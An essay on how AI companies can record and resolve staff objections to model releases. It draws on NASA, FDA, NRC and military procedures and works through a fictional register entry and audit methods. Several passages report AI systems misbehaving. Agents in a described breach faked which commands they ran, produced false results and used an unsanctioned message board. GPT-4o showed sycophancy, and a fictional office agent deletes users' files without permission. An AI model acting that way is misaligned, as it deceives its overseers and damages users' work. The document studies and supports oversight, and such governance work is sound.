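The most obvious gap in the table is between intake and acceptance. California's rules can lead to a record of the tester's objection and the EU's to a record of the company's reasons, but neither requires the two records to be linked. Her report could stay with the company's investigators while the chief scientist's decision goes in the Model Report. Someone reading the decision would see a confident argument and no sign that the person who tested the filter disagreed.

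The AI Office might argue that a decision to overrule a tester is a "key decision" that the company must keep track of. That would be a sensible interpretation, but a company could reply that the release was the key decision and the disagreement was only part of the discussion. NASA's dissent procedure is much less ambiguous because it requires a written decision on the dissent itself.

Companies could add the missing link to their frameworks without waiting for legislators, and California would then enforce those frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) already contains sample wording that draws on the Code and SB 53.

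### Washington could override the states

No federal statute had replaced these state laws by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override some of them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

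A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are most of the subjects the three state laws cover. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill in July. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but she has not released the full text. Democrats will control both houses from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so her version may have a better chance.

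A federal law could also improve on state laws. A draft that the same sponsors circulated in June would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with full access to company records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These auditors could talk to the testers and find objections that nobody had attached to the decision.

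For now, the US federal government has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, so it gives staff and outsiders no right to a record.

### Cost and secrecy

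Technology companies mainly complain that laws of this kind cost too much and expose secrets. Several trade groups opposed SB 53 or demanded changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis, though Anthropic supported the bill. Matt Schruers, head of one of those groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argues that differing state rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

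The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of recording safety decisions.

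The cost argument against these duties is weak. Most of them apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the Code lets small companies do less, and the three state laws are very similar. Recording who objected and what happened next costs little compared with training and testing a frontier model. The argument would be stronger if a law required a full investigation of every casual remark, because staff would then have less time for serious objections.

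Secrecy justifies restricting who reads a safety record, but not failing to keep one. A detailed record of a filter's failures could help an attacker get past it, and a record of training methods could help a competitor. The laws already limit who reads such documents. California allows redactions and keeps several kinds of report out of public records requests. In the EU, the AI Office gets a nearly complete Model Report under a duty of confidentiality, while the public gets at most a summary.

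If a model causes harm, a tester's written warning would help the victims' lawyers in a lawsuit, so managers have a motive to tell staff to raise concerns by phone. A duty to record dissent could therefore reduce written dissent. The FDA's reviewers did write down blunt objections, but they were reviewing another organisation's product, so they had less to lose if their objections proved correct.

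The Code's recital on incidents suggests a partial answer. Under it, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and legislators could give recorded objections the same status. They could go further and keep such objections out of court, but people harmed by a model would then lose some of their best evidence.

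## What a complete record contains, with a worked example

In almost every case so far, outsiders can no longer trace the objection after a different point. The table lists the six steps from intake to closure for one objection from each case. "None known" means that no public source shows the step, though the company may have unpublished records of it.

| Case | Intake | Risk owner | Remediation | Residual risk | Acceptance or refusal | Closure |
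|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger O-rings | Memos and problem reports | One manager, who also judged and waived his own constraint | Redesign unfinished | Understated, with credit for a backup that NASA had ruled out | Waivers that senior managers had not heard of | Closed without a fix |
| Eteplirsen | Signed reviews | Woodcock, who was a party to the dispute | New data, same drug and dose | Argued at length by both sides | Signed, with reasons, but without the financial one | Result of the required trial missing |
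| GPT-4o update | Confirmed only afterwards | None known | None known before launch | None known | Reason published later, without a name | None known |
| OpenAI monitoring emails | Emails that reporters read | None known | None, according to two employees | None known | A reported reply about the schedule | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A summary in an interview | None known | OpenAI hoped to train the base model further | No results or limit published | Refusal, without a named decision-maker | Unclear |
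| SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra | Dated findings | None known | Retest published, but not what OpenAI changed | Described by SecureBio | No name | No criterion known |
| METR's objection to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Published reviews | None known | A later change of position, with no known link to the reviews | Set out in the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None known |

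People usually wrote the objection down somewhere. But in five of the seven cases no outsider can tell who had to deal with it, and the only known closing entry, for the O-rings, was false. We know about these cases because something went wrong or somebody chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how often records fail, but they are still a good guide to what a record should contain.

### Eighteen fields

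Each of these fields would have filled a gap in at least one earlier case.

| Field | What somebody enters | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The next in an unbroken series | Marshall gave the first O-ring erosion no tracking number |
| Date | The day of the objection and of every later entry | OpenAI described its testers' doubts only after the rollback |
| Objector | A name, or a code if the person needs protection | One FDA reviewer spoke only anonymously |
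| Model version | The exact build, instructions, filters and tools | Nobody outside OpenAI can match the model SecureBio retested to the one released |
| Claim | The objection in the objector's own words | OpenAI and its employees describe the sycophancy warning differently |
| Evidence | Test results, examples or observations | "Slightly off" gave managers little to examine |
| What would satisfy the objector | A test and a result, or a change | An A/B test could not answer the worry about flattery |
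| Risk owner | One named person | Nobody is known to have owned the monitoring emails |
| Deadline | A date before the next release gate | The shuttle flew eight times after a deadline for reviewing its joints |
| Remediation | What changed and who changed it | OpenAI's fix for SecureBio's finding is unknown |
| Retest | The same measure, on new cases | A model can learn to pass one particular test |
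| Residual risk | The remaining rate, its uncertainty and what nobody tested | A NASA chart relied on a backup seal that might not work |
| Accepting authority | A name, a post and the source of the authority | The person who accepted GPT-6.2 Astra's risk is unknown |
| Reasons | Everything that influenced the decision | Woodcock left Sarepta's finances out of hers |
| Conditions | Limits on use, monitoring and further work | The FDA required another trial of eteplirsen |
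| Expiry | The date on which permission ends | Eteplirsen stayed on sale when its trial was late |
| Objector's answer | Agreement, disagreement or no reply, with reasons | Marshall's director thought Thiokol was unanimous |
| Closure evidence | The results, set against the agreed criteria | Marshall closed the O-ring problem before anyone had fixed it |

Asking what would satisfy the objector is probably the least familiar of these and may be the most useful. If somebody had asked OpenAI's testers in April 2025, they might have proposed a direct test for flattery. A tester who can't name a test could ask for another week with the model, or for a second opinion from someone who studies emotional reliance on chatbots. The objector's answer shouldn't give her a veto, because she might ask for something impossible. The accepting authority can set a different criterion but should explain why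 before the retest.

The model version has to cover more than the weights, including the system's standing instructions, because two systems with identical weights can behave quite differently. OpenAI, for example, reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by changing its standing instructions. The record should also include any commercial reasons for the decision. A release date can be a legitimate reason for accepting a small risk, but readers should be able to see that it was a reason.

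### Changes of status and the rule for reopening

An entry is always open, assigned, awaiting decision, accepted until a stated date, refused or closed. People may move it only in these ways:

| Change | Who makes it | What they must enter |
|---|---|---|
| Open to assigned | The keeper of the register | An owner and a deadline |
| Assigned to awaiting decision | The risk owner | The fix, the retest and the residual risk |
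| Awaiting decision to assigned | The accepting authority | What is still missing |
| Awaiting decision to accepted | The accepting authority | Reasons, conditions, expiry date and the objector's answer |
| Awaiting decision to refused | The accepting authority | Reasons, and what would change the decision |
| Refused to assigned | The keeper of the register | The new version or proposed fix |
| Awaiting decision or accepted to closed | A reviewer who neither owned the fix nor accepted the risk | Evidence that meets the criteria |
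| Accepted to assigned | The register itself at expiry, or anyone who finds a broken condition | The date or the broken condition |
| Closed to assigned | Anyone, including the objector | The new evidence or the change |

An entry can't go straight from open to closed, and it can't close just because it is old. Accepted entries stay on the list of open problems. A refused entry also stays open if the company plans to build another model from the same base, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

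A closed or accepted entry should reopen under its old number if a change to the model, its safeguards or its permitted use could affect the result, if a test or incident shows a higher risk than the entry states, or if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's missing biology filter would have met the last condition.

The US military has a similar rule. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires someone with the right authority to accept a risk again if new data show that it is higher or lower than previously thought. According to conference slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, an acceptance holds only for a specific configuration of the system, used in a specific way and place.

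AI companies change their models far more often than the military changes an aircraft, so reopening every entry for every build could overwhelm the staff. The company can automate much of this work by rerunning the original test on each new build. If the result is no worse than the one that closed the entry, a reviewer can close it again the same day.

### Intake: an objection that stays with the document

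At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a draft letter or report goes to everyone who has to agree to it before an official signs it. A staff member who disagrees can file a non-concurrence under a directive approved in November 2020 (NRC, 2020). The procedure is open to the document's author, contributors and reviewers, but not to contractors.

The employee normally has to discuss the problem with her supervisor first. If that doesn't settle it, she fills in the first part of a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and what she would do instead. The programme's manager checks that she is eligible and gives the form a tracking number. Her supervisor comments in the second part. If she has asked for a written reply, a coordinator drafts a summary of the issues, the employee corrects it, and the agreed version goes into the third part with the agency's answer.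 The answer should be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the decision.

The whole package, including the objection and the answer, then goes back to everyone who had to agree to the document. Any of them can withdraw their agreement after reading it. A manager above the official who will sign the document approves the answer, and the official normally signs only after that. If the document is going to the NRC's executive director or its commissioners, the form must go with it. NRC staff also told the commissioners in the text of one paper on reactor inspections that they had considered a non-concurrence.

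The agreed summary is useful because it makes it much harder to answer a different objection from the one the employee raised. Sending the package round again would have shown Marshall's director that Thiokol's engineers opposed launching Challenger.

The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025) is a completed form that shows this in practice. GE-Hitachi, a reactor builder, had asked the agency to interpret a safety rule for its BWRX-300 reactor. In April 2025, two senior engineers and a branch chief objected to their managers' proposed reply. They argued that the reply contradicted the agency's long-standing interpretation and would relax the rule for the whole industry without public consultation. They also suggested alternatives, such as letting companies apply for an exemption.

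Greg Bowman, the manager who approved the agency's answer, responded on 14 July under five headings. An expert from the NRC's research office had helped him assess the objection. He concluded that the managers had interpreted the rule correctly, so he left the letter unchanged. The cover page states that the three employees "continued to non-concur". The record also includes the arguments he chose not to pursue. For instance, the staff had examined earlier licensing decisions in detail, but Bowman wrote that he didn't need to, because what mattered was what the regulations required.

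The NRC redacted most of the form's technical content, so outsiders can see that the managers answered each point but often can't judge how good the answers were. The supervisors' comments added very little. One supervisor was herself an objector, another had no responsibility for the letter, and the third wrote only that he had read and understood the objection.

An AI company should change two of the NRC's rules. If an objector is eventually persuaded, the NRC keeps the form but removes any sign of the dispute from the official copy of the document. An employee can also ask to be removed from the list of people who must agree. The document then no longer shows her name, and the non-concurrence procedure doesn't apply. Her supervisor has to tell the official who signs, but later readers won't know she asked to be removed. In an AI company, the disputed document would be the recommendation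 to release the model. It should list the number of every objection, including resolved ones, and outside testers should also be able to file objections.

### Acceptance: larger risks go to more senior people

MIL-STD-882E sorts each risk by how bad an accident could be and how often it is likely to happen. A catastrophic accident could kill somebody or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million, and a marginal one could cause an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible. The standard combines the two ratings like this:

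| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings come from the May 2012 text. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, dates the current issue to September 2023.

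The result determines who may accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the manager of a weapons programme can accept low and medium risks, the executive above the manager can accept serious ones, and the official in charge of all purchasing for that service or for the whole department can accept high ones. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Every risk must be accepted before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

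For an AI company, "before exposure" should include internal tests, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The company would also need someone to speak for customers or the public, who bear much of the risk and take no part in the decision.

The table makes it harder for managers to keep a large risk to themselves, as Lawrence Mulloy did with the launch constraint on the O-rings. But it gives them a motive to rate the risk lower, so someone other than the manager or the risk owner should choose the rating.

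The military's figures won't all suit AI. A model that could help somebody kill thousands of people falls into the same top category as a machine that might kill one, so a company would need at least one category above it. It's also hard to estimate how often a model will do something it has never done in a test. MIL-STD-882E acknowledges a similar problem with ordinary software, and says that the assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". The standard also considers how much control the software has. For a given severity, software that acts without leaving anyone time to intervene gets the strictest analysis and testing. By analogy, an agent that deletes files immediately needs more scrutiny than one that asks first. Where nobody can estimate a rate, as with deliberate sabotage by a model, the company should use only severity and control to decide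 who signs.

The standard also lists the minimum contents of a hazard register, including the risk assessments, the chosen safeguards, proof that they work and every risk acceptance. The list doesn't include who raised the hazard or whether they agreed with the outcome, so a company that followed it could still leave the dissent out of its records.

### Open items: permission with a dated list of defects

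Nearly every system goes into use with some known faults. US federal agencies deal with this through an authorisation to operate, which Butler and Douglas's *Authorization to Operate Field Guide* describes as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and explicitly accept the risk.

The procedure comes from the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by NIST, the US standards institute. Assessors test the system's security and privacy protections, and staff fix what they can. They list the remaining defects, and the actions planned to correct them, in a plan of action and milestones. The Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment and Authorization Handbook* (2025) places this plan before the authorisation step, so the authorising official can see the unfinished work before signing. The official is then responsible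 and accountable for the risk, according to the NIST text that ATO Pathways reproduces.

NIST also treats responding to a risk and deciding to authorise the system as separate tasks. An AI company should do the same, because a release depends on all the risks together. Ten small risks may each be acceptable and still add up to a model that nobody should release. The release decision should therefore have its own page, listing the number, status, owner and next date of every open entry in the risk register.

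Agencies can replace periodic reauthorisation with continuous monitoring if the monitoring is good enough. That works for routine changes, but people can easily keep moving the dates in a plan, so an accepted safety risk should keep a fixed expiry date. A request to renew the acceptance should go to a more senior person and include the number of earlier acceptances, because repeated waivers helped make the O-ring damage seem normal.

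### An agent that deletes files

A fictional company plans to release an office agent on 20 March. The agent sorts and edits files on customers' computers and will carry out about 200,000 tasks a day. The company's rules require tests to show with 95% confidence that the agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1% of tasks. On 2 March a tester files an objection.

In entry 118, dated 2 March, T-14 (the staff ombudsman holds the name) objects to the release of build 4.0.17 with standard instructions and the delete tool on: "The agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. We shouldn't release it like this." The agent did this in 18 of 400 test runs (4.5%), and the limit is 1%. T-14 would be satisfied by "a fixed build with an upper bound below 1%, on tasks that the repair team hasn't seen", which is also the closure criterion. Marta Lindholm, from file tools, is the risk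 owner, and her answer is due on 13 March. The entry's status is "assigned".

An agent exactly at the limit would fail about four times in 400 runs, so 18 failures are far too many to attribute to chance. Lindholm's team finds that the agent deletes files mostly to free up space when a disk is full, and the team changes the delete tool.

> **Entry 118, 13 March.** Lindholm: "In build 4.0.21 the delete tool rejects any file that the user hasn't named and the agent hasn't created. The agent can still empty a file by overwriting it, and we haven't fixed that." The test team's retest on new tasks gave a result of 3 of 600 (0.5%), with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.3%. The criterion was not met. Nobody has tested shared drives. The entry is awaiting a decision.

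The entry can't close yet, even though the measured rate is half the limit. If the true rate at which the agent deleted files without permission were 1.3% of tasks, there would still be about a 5% chance of three or fewer failures in 600 runs. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance would be about 15%. Three failures in nearly 800 runs would have been enough to close the entry, so the problem is partly that the team ran too few tests.

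At 200,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.5% means about 1,000 unauthorised deletions daily, and 1.3% would mean 2,600. An individual customer might rarely notice the fault, but it would happen constantly across the whole service. MIL-STD-882E similarly rates likelihood separately for a single item and for a whole fleet. The company rates the risk as frequent and marginal, which makes it serious, on condition that customers can restore deleted files. At this company, a serious risk goes to a vice-president.

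> Entry 118, 20 March. Accepting authority: Colin Strand, vice-president for products, under the rule for serious risks. Decision: "For 30 days, I accept this risk and waive the 1% requirement. I have assumed a rate of 1.3%, not 0.5%." Reasons: "Customers can restore their files, so most deletions will only be a nuisance. The release also fixes a security flaw in the current version. We promised customers this date, and that influenced me too." Conditions: (1) Deleted and overwritten files stay recoverable for 30 days. (2) The agent has no access to shared drives. (3) Staff check 1,000 randomly chosen tasks a day, and the agent loses its delete and overwrite functions if more than 70 of 7,000 fail in a week. (4) The test team runs exactly 2,000 new tasks by 15 April. Customer representative: agrees. Earlier acceptances of this risk: none. Status: accepted until 19 April, when the delete and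 overwrite functions switch off unless somebody renews this decision.

> Entry 118, 20 March. Objector's answer: "I disagree. The fix is better than I expected, but we don't know that the rate is below 1%. We should expect about 1,000 deletions a day, or 30,000 before this expires. Being able to restore a file doesn't help a customer who doesn't notice it's gone. The larger test would take two weeks, and I would wait for it." Strand's reply: "I've read this before signing. T-14 is right about customers who don't notice, so the agent will show a list of deleted and overwritten files after each task. I don't think the remaining risk justifies leaving the security flaw open for two more weeks."

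Strand may be wrong, and a reader who thinks so can identify the exact point of disagreement, which is whether the security fix is worth two weeks of avoidable deletions. The tester's answer improved the release without stopping it. If Strand had asked her only after launch, customers would have started without the list.

The third condition is there because customers' tasks may be easier or harder than the ones the testers invented, so the live rate could differ from both test results.

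> Entry 118, 14 April. The test team found 6 cases in 2,000 new tasks on build 4.0.21 (0.3%), with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.6%. The live checks stayed below the limit every week. The objector replied, "This answers my objection. I still think 1% is too high for a product with this many users, and I've opened entry 131 about it."

> **Entry 118, 16 April. Status: closed.** Ruth Amsel of internal audit, who took no part in the fix or the acceptance, closed the case because the test of 14 April meets the criterion of 2 March. The case must be reopened if a new build fails the same test, the agent gets access to shared drives, files are no longer recoverable, or the live limit is exceeded.

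Strand fixed the number of runs at 2,000 in advance. This matters because a team that keeps testing until the upper bound drops below the limit can close the entry on a lucky streak, and the bound's true confidence level is then lower than 95%. If the larger test had found 14 failures, the entry would have stayed open, because the upper bound would have been about 1.1% even though the measured rate was only 0.7%.

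Even at 0.3%, the agent deletes files without permission about 600 times a day. The company has met its rule, so entry 118 can close. Entry 131 is about whether the rule is good enough. More test runs won't settle that, so somebody has to decide how many deletions are tolerable and explain why.

### Do forms replace judgment?

A sceptic could object that NASA had plenty of forms. Brian Russell's memo gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, but none was that the joint had been fixed. People who have to fill in 18 fields may likewise focus on completing the record instead of fixing the problem.

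Safety researchers call this kind of paperwork clutter. *Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the actual work any safer. It traces clutter to duplicated work, rules applied too widely, and instructions more detailed than a job needs. A register could easily have all three problems. A tester might have to copy her results from one system into another, a typing error might require the same form as a chemical weapons risk, and a manager might demand three paragraphs where one sentence would do.

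I think the criticism is right about many registers but weaker against fields that somebody uses to make a decision. Without the expiry date, nobody would have had to look at entry 118 again in April. The company should consider deleting any field that hasn't affected a decision in a year. It should also link to test results instead of copying them, and keep most entries to a page. The NRC tells objectors to include only what is needed for the decision, yet its form on the GE-Hitachi letter ran to 31 pages.

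Strand should also write his reasons without an AI tool. Otherwise the tester might be arguing with text that nobody believed. A short, clumsy explanation is more useful if it gives his actual reasons. Even so, a form can't guarantee careful thought, and a manager who has already decided to release can probably fill in every field.

### Does a register slow releases?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) non-concurrences historically took 59 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Another procedure, for challenging positions the agency has already adopted, had a target of 135 business days, during which an AI company might release two models. The NRC didn't always meet that target.

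But the delays seem avoidable. In March 2026 the NRC cut its targets to 11–15 business days for non-concurrences and 11–21 for the other procedure. It now ranks each dispute by its importance for safety, checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and lets the people handling a dispute work only on that until they finish, instead of on top of their normal jobs as before. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended that the agency continue to scale its responses to how much an issue matters for safety.

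Two trials of the new process took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the reviews would be just as thorough. Two trials are too few to show that, and an agency under political pressure to work faster has a reason to be optimistic. Still, much of the old delay apparently came from people being busy with other work, and a company can fix that without weakening the review.

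Formal disputes are also rare. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and has about ten disputes or fewer. AI companies may have more, since their technology is newer and their testers are looking for faults. But the 18 days between SecureBio's first findings and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra were enough for a fix and a retest, and recording an owner, a reason and a signature would have added perhaps an hour.

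The record should be shorter for minor objections. One way to do this is with three tiers:

| Tier | Which objections | What the record contains | Answer due | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Minor, reversible harm, or an impression without evidence yet | Number, date, objector, version, claim, owner, answer and the objector's reply | 2 working days | None, unless others report the same thing |
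| Full | A missed safety limit, or harm that is serious or hard to reverse | All 18 fields | 10 working days | The release waits for acceptance or closure |
| Severe | Possible deaths, very large losses, help with weapons of mass destruction, or loss of control over a model | All 18 fields, an independent review, the chief executive's decision and notice to the board | 15 working days | The release waits, and so does any training or internal use that creates the danger |

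A short entry can close once somebody has answered it and the objector has had a chance to reply. The deadlines are guesses based on the NRC's new targets, and a company should adjust them once it has some experience. Managers shouldn't blame the objector if a release is late, and the NRC explicitly tells its own managers this.

The main danger is that somebody puts an objection in the wrong tier. A tester's remark that GPT-4o felt "slightly off" would have started as a short entry, and a busy manager could have answered it in one line. So if two or more people report similar problems, their entries should be combined into a full one. That rule might well have applied in April 2025. An objector should also be able to ask someone outside the release team to move her entry to a higher tier. Because few people will look at the short entries again, that person should reread a random sample of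 them every few months.

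## How an outside reviewer checks the record

An outside reviewer has to compare a company's register with evidence that the register's keepers don't control, such as raw test results and what staff remember. Suppose the company with the file-deleting office agent asks her to review its register. The company has closed 1,200 entries in two years, and 180 of the objections in the register concern the agent.

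An outside reviewer can follow a sample of closed entries from the objection to the decision, and work back from the release to every objection that was open on the release date. The reviewer also needs to interview staff and read their messages, then check whether the objections they raised are in the register.

### From an objection to its evidence

The reviewer should get a complete list of entry numbers before choosing any entries, so that nobody can remove an awkward one after she announces her choice. She should then pick at random, because the company, if it picks the sample, will tend to offer entries with tidy files, even if it means well.

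For each entry, the reviewer opens the original test results. With entry 118, she would count the failures in the 2,000 runs herself, check that customers received the build that the team tested, and confirm that somebody wrote the closure criterion before the retest. She could also ask T-14, through the ombudsman, whether the answers in the entry are T-14's own. She should decide beforehand what counts as missing evidence, or she will be tempted to excuse near misses.

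If 5% of the closed entries lack evidence, each random pick has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all of 59 picks are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A sample of 59 therefore finds at least one bad entry with a probability of just over 95%. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of closed entries without evidence | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
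| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the register makes little difference to the sample size needed. If the company had closed only 200 entries, the reviewer would still need to check 51 of them to detect a 5% fault rate.

Even if the reviewer finds no problems in a sample of 59 entries, the register may still contain some. If 12 of the 1,200 entries lacked evidence, she would miss all 12 more than half the time, and one of them might concern help with chemical weapons. She should therefore read every severe entry and sample only the rest.

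A reviewer who finds a bad entry should look for others with the same cause. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrongly recorded the O-ring problem as closed after a request to clear out problems open for more than six months. A reviewer who found that entry would have wanted to see everything else that staff closed in response to the request.

### From the release back to every objection

The reviewer next takes the page of open entries that Colin Strand's company prepared for the release on 20 March. She uses the audit trail to reconstruct the register as it stood that day, then compares the two. If the page lists 14 open entries about the agent and the register had 17, somebody may have had a good reason to leave three out, but that was also a decision, and the record needs to include who made it and why.

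She also looks for gaps in the register's numbering and for test results that missed a limit, since each of those results should have led to an entry. An AI company runs so many automated tests that she would need a program to compare the results with the register, but this is one of the easier checks to automate.

She should then ask Strand why he approved the release and compare his answer with the reasons he wrote down. A reviewer who read only the documents would not have learned that Janet Woodcock was thinking about Sarepta's finances when she approved eteplirsen.

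For a model that is never released outside the company, the reviewer can work back from the start date of each training run or internal test, instead of a launch date, and check which objections were open that day.

### Objections that never reached the register

The first two checks can't find an objection that someone made by phone and nobody wrote down, so the reviewer also has to talk to people. She should choose them herself and include all the agent's testers, a random selection of engineers and some people who have left. She should ask what worried them, and whom they told, before showing them the register, because seeing it would steer their memories. She can also search their messages for phrases such as "not ready" and "before we ship".

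Suppose the reviewer finds 60 different objections to the agent in the interviews and messages, and 45 of them are in the register. Coverage is 45/60, or 75%. If the 60 were a random sample of all the objections, the true coverage could plausibly be from about 63% to 84%.

She can also estimate how many objections are missing. If the 180 registered objections are 75% of the total, the total is 180/0.75, or 240, and about 60 were never registered. She has found 15 of those, so there may be another 45 she hasn't found.

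Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. It works only if marked fish are as easy to catch as the others. Objections probably don't meet the equivalent condition, so the estimate of 240 is rough. People are more likely both to register a loud dispute and to remember it, which makes coverage look too high. Someone with a grievance may talk mostly about the objections that managers ignored, which makes coverage look too low.

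The reviewer can learn more from the 15 missing objections than from the percentage. They might all be minor complaints that a manager resolved the same afternoon, or one might be a warning like the one OpenAI's executives received about monitoring. The reviewer should find out how each one went missing. A search of messages could have found the Slack channel where OpenAI's testers discussed sycophancy, but it would have missed the FDA reviewer who kept quiet about Woodcock's draft, because there was no record of that objection.

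### A fingerprint held outside the company

All these checks work only if nobody has rewritten the old entries, but the company controls the computers that hold them. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a very different one. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

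In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, h(i−1), so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry back to the first.

A toy version shows how changing an early entry changes the final fingerprint. It starts at 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits. The three tests of the office agent found 18, 3 and 6 failures, so the fingerprints are 18, 29 and 09. If somebody later changes the 18 to an 8, the fingerprints become 08, 59 and 19. The final fingerprint no longer matches, even though the last two entries are the same. Somebody could easily hide the change in this toy version by changing the second entry as well, which is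 why real systems use a function like SHA-256.

Even with a good function, somebody inside the company could change an old entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints so that the chain still looks intact. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to an outside reviewer at regular intervals. If she later recalculates the chain up to that point and gets a different fingerprint, somebody has changed an entry it covered. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the register's contents, so the company can send it every day with almost no loss of secrecy. If the company sent it only once a year, staff could rewrite recent entries for months without being noticed. If an entry contains an honest mistake, staff should correct it in a new entry rather than edit the old one.

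A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that no objection is missing. A false test result entered on the first day gets a valid fingerprint, and the chain preserves it like any other entry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a similar problem from the Hugging Face breach, where AI agents found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. More than 7% of the transcripts examined contained such false results, though all of them seemed to be small tests of the trick.

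### What companies have promised reviewers

Few AI companies have publicly promised the kind of access this review needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve companies' published policies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored each policy from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. One researcher first scored how each policy identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and another scored its governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

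The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of good examples can't fully explain the low scores.

The companies described how they would make decisions much better than how anybody would check those decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on when to proceed with a model. Seven scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, because its policy is subject to independent internal audit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the auditors examine AI risks or only procedure. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

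A zero means the policy doesn't mention the practice. A company may audit itself without saying so, or break a promise that earned it a high score. SaferAI's researchers read only the published policies and say their scores involve judgement. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. That policy scored 90% on external audit for promising a yearly check. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, before the revisions of 2026. The scores are therefore good evidence of what an outsider could hold these companies to at the time, but they reveal little about what happened inside them.

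In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access an auditor can have: sending questions to a model, examining its internal workings, and seeing material around it such as code, documentation and internal test results. The surrounding material matters most for checking a decision record, because an auditor could have complete access to a model's weights without learning that a tester had objected to its release. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

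### METR's six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much a reviewer can do with limited time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

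OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left on a message board they weren't supposed to have. The investigators could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

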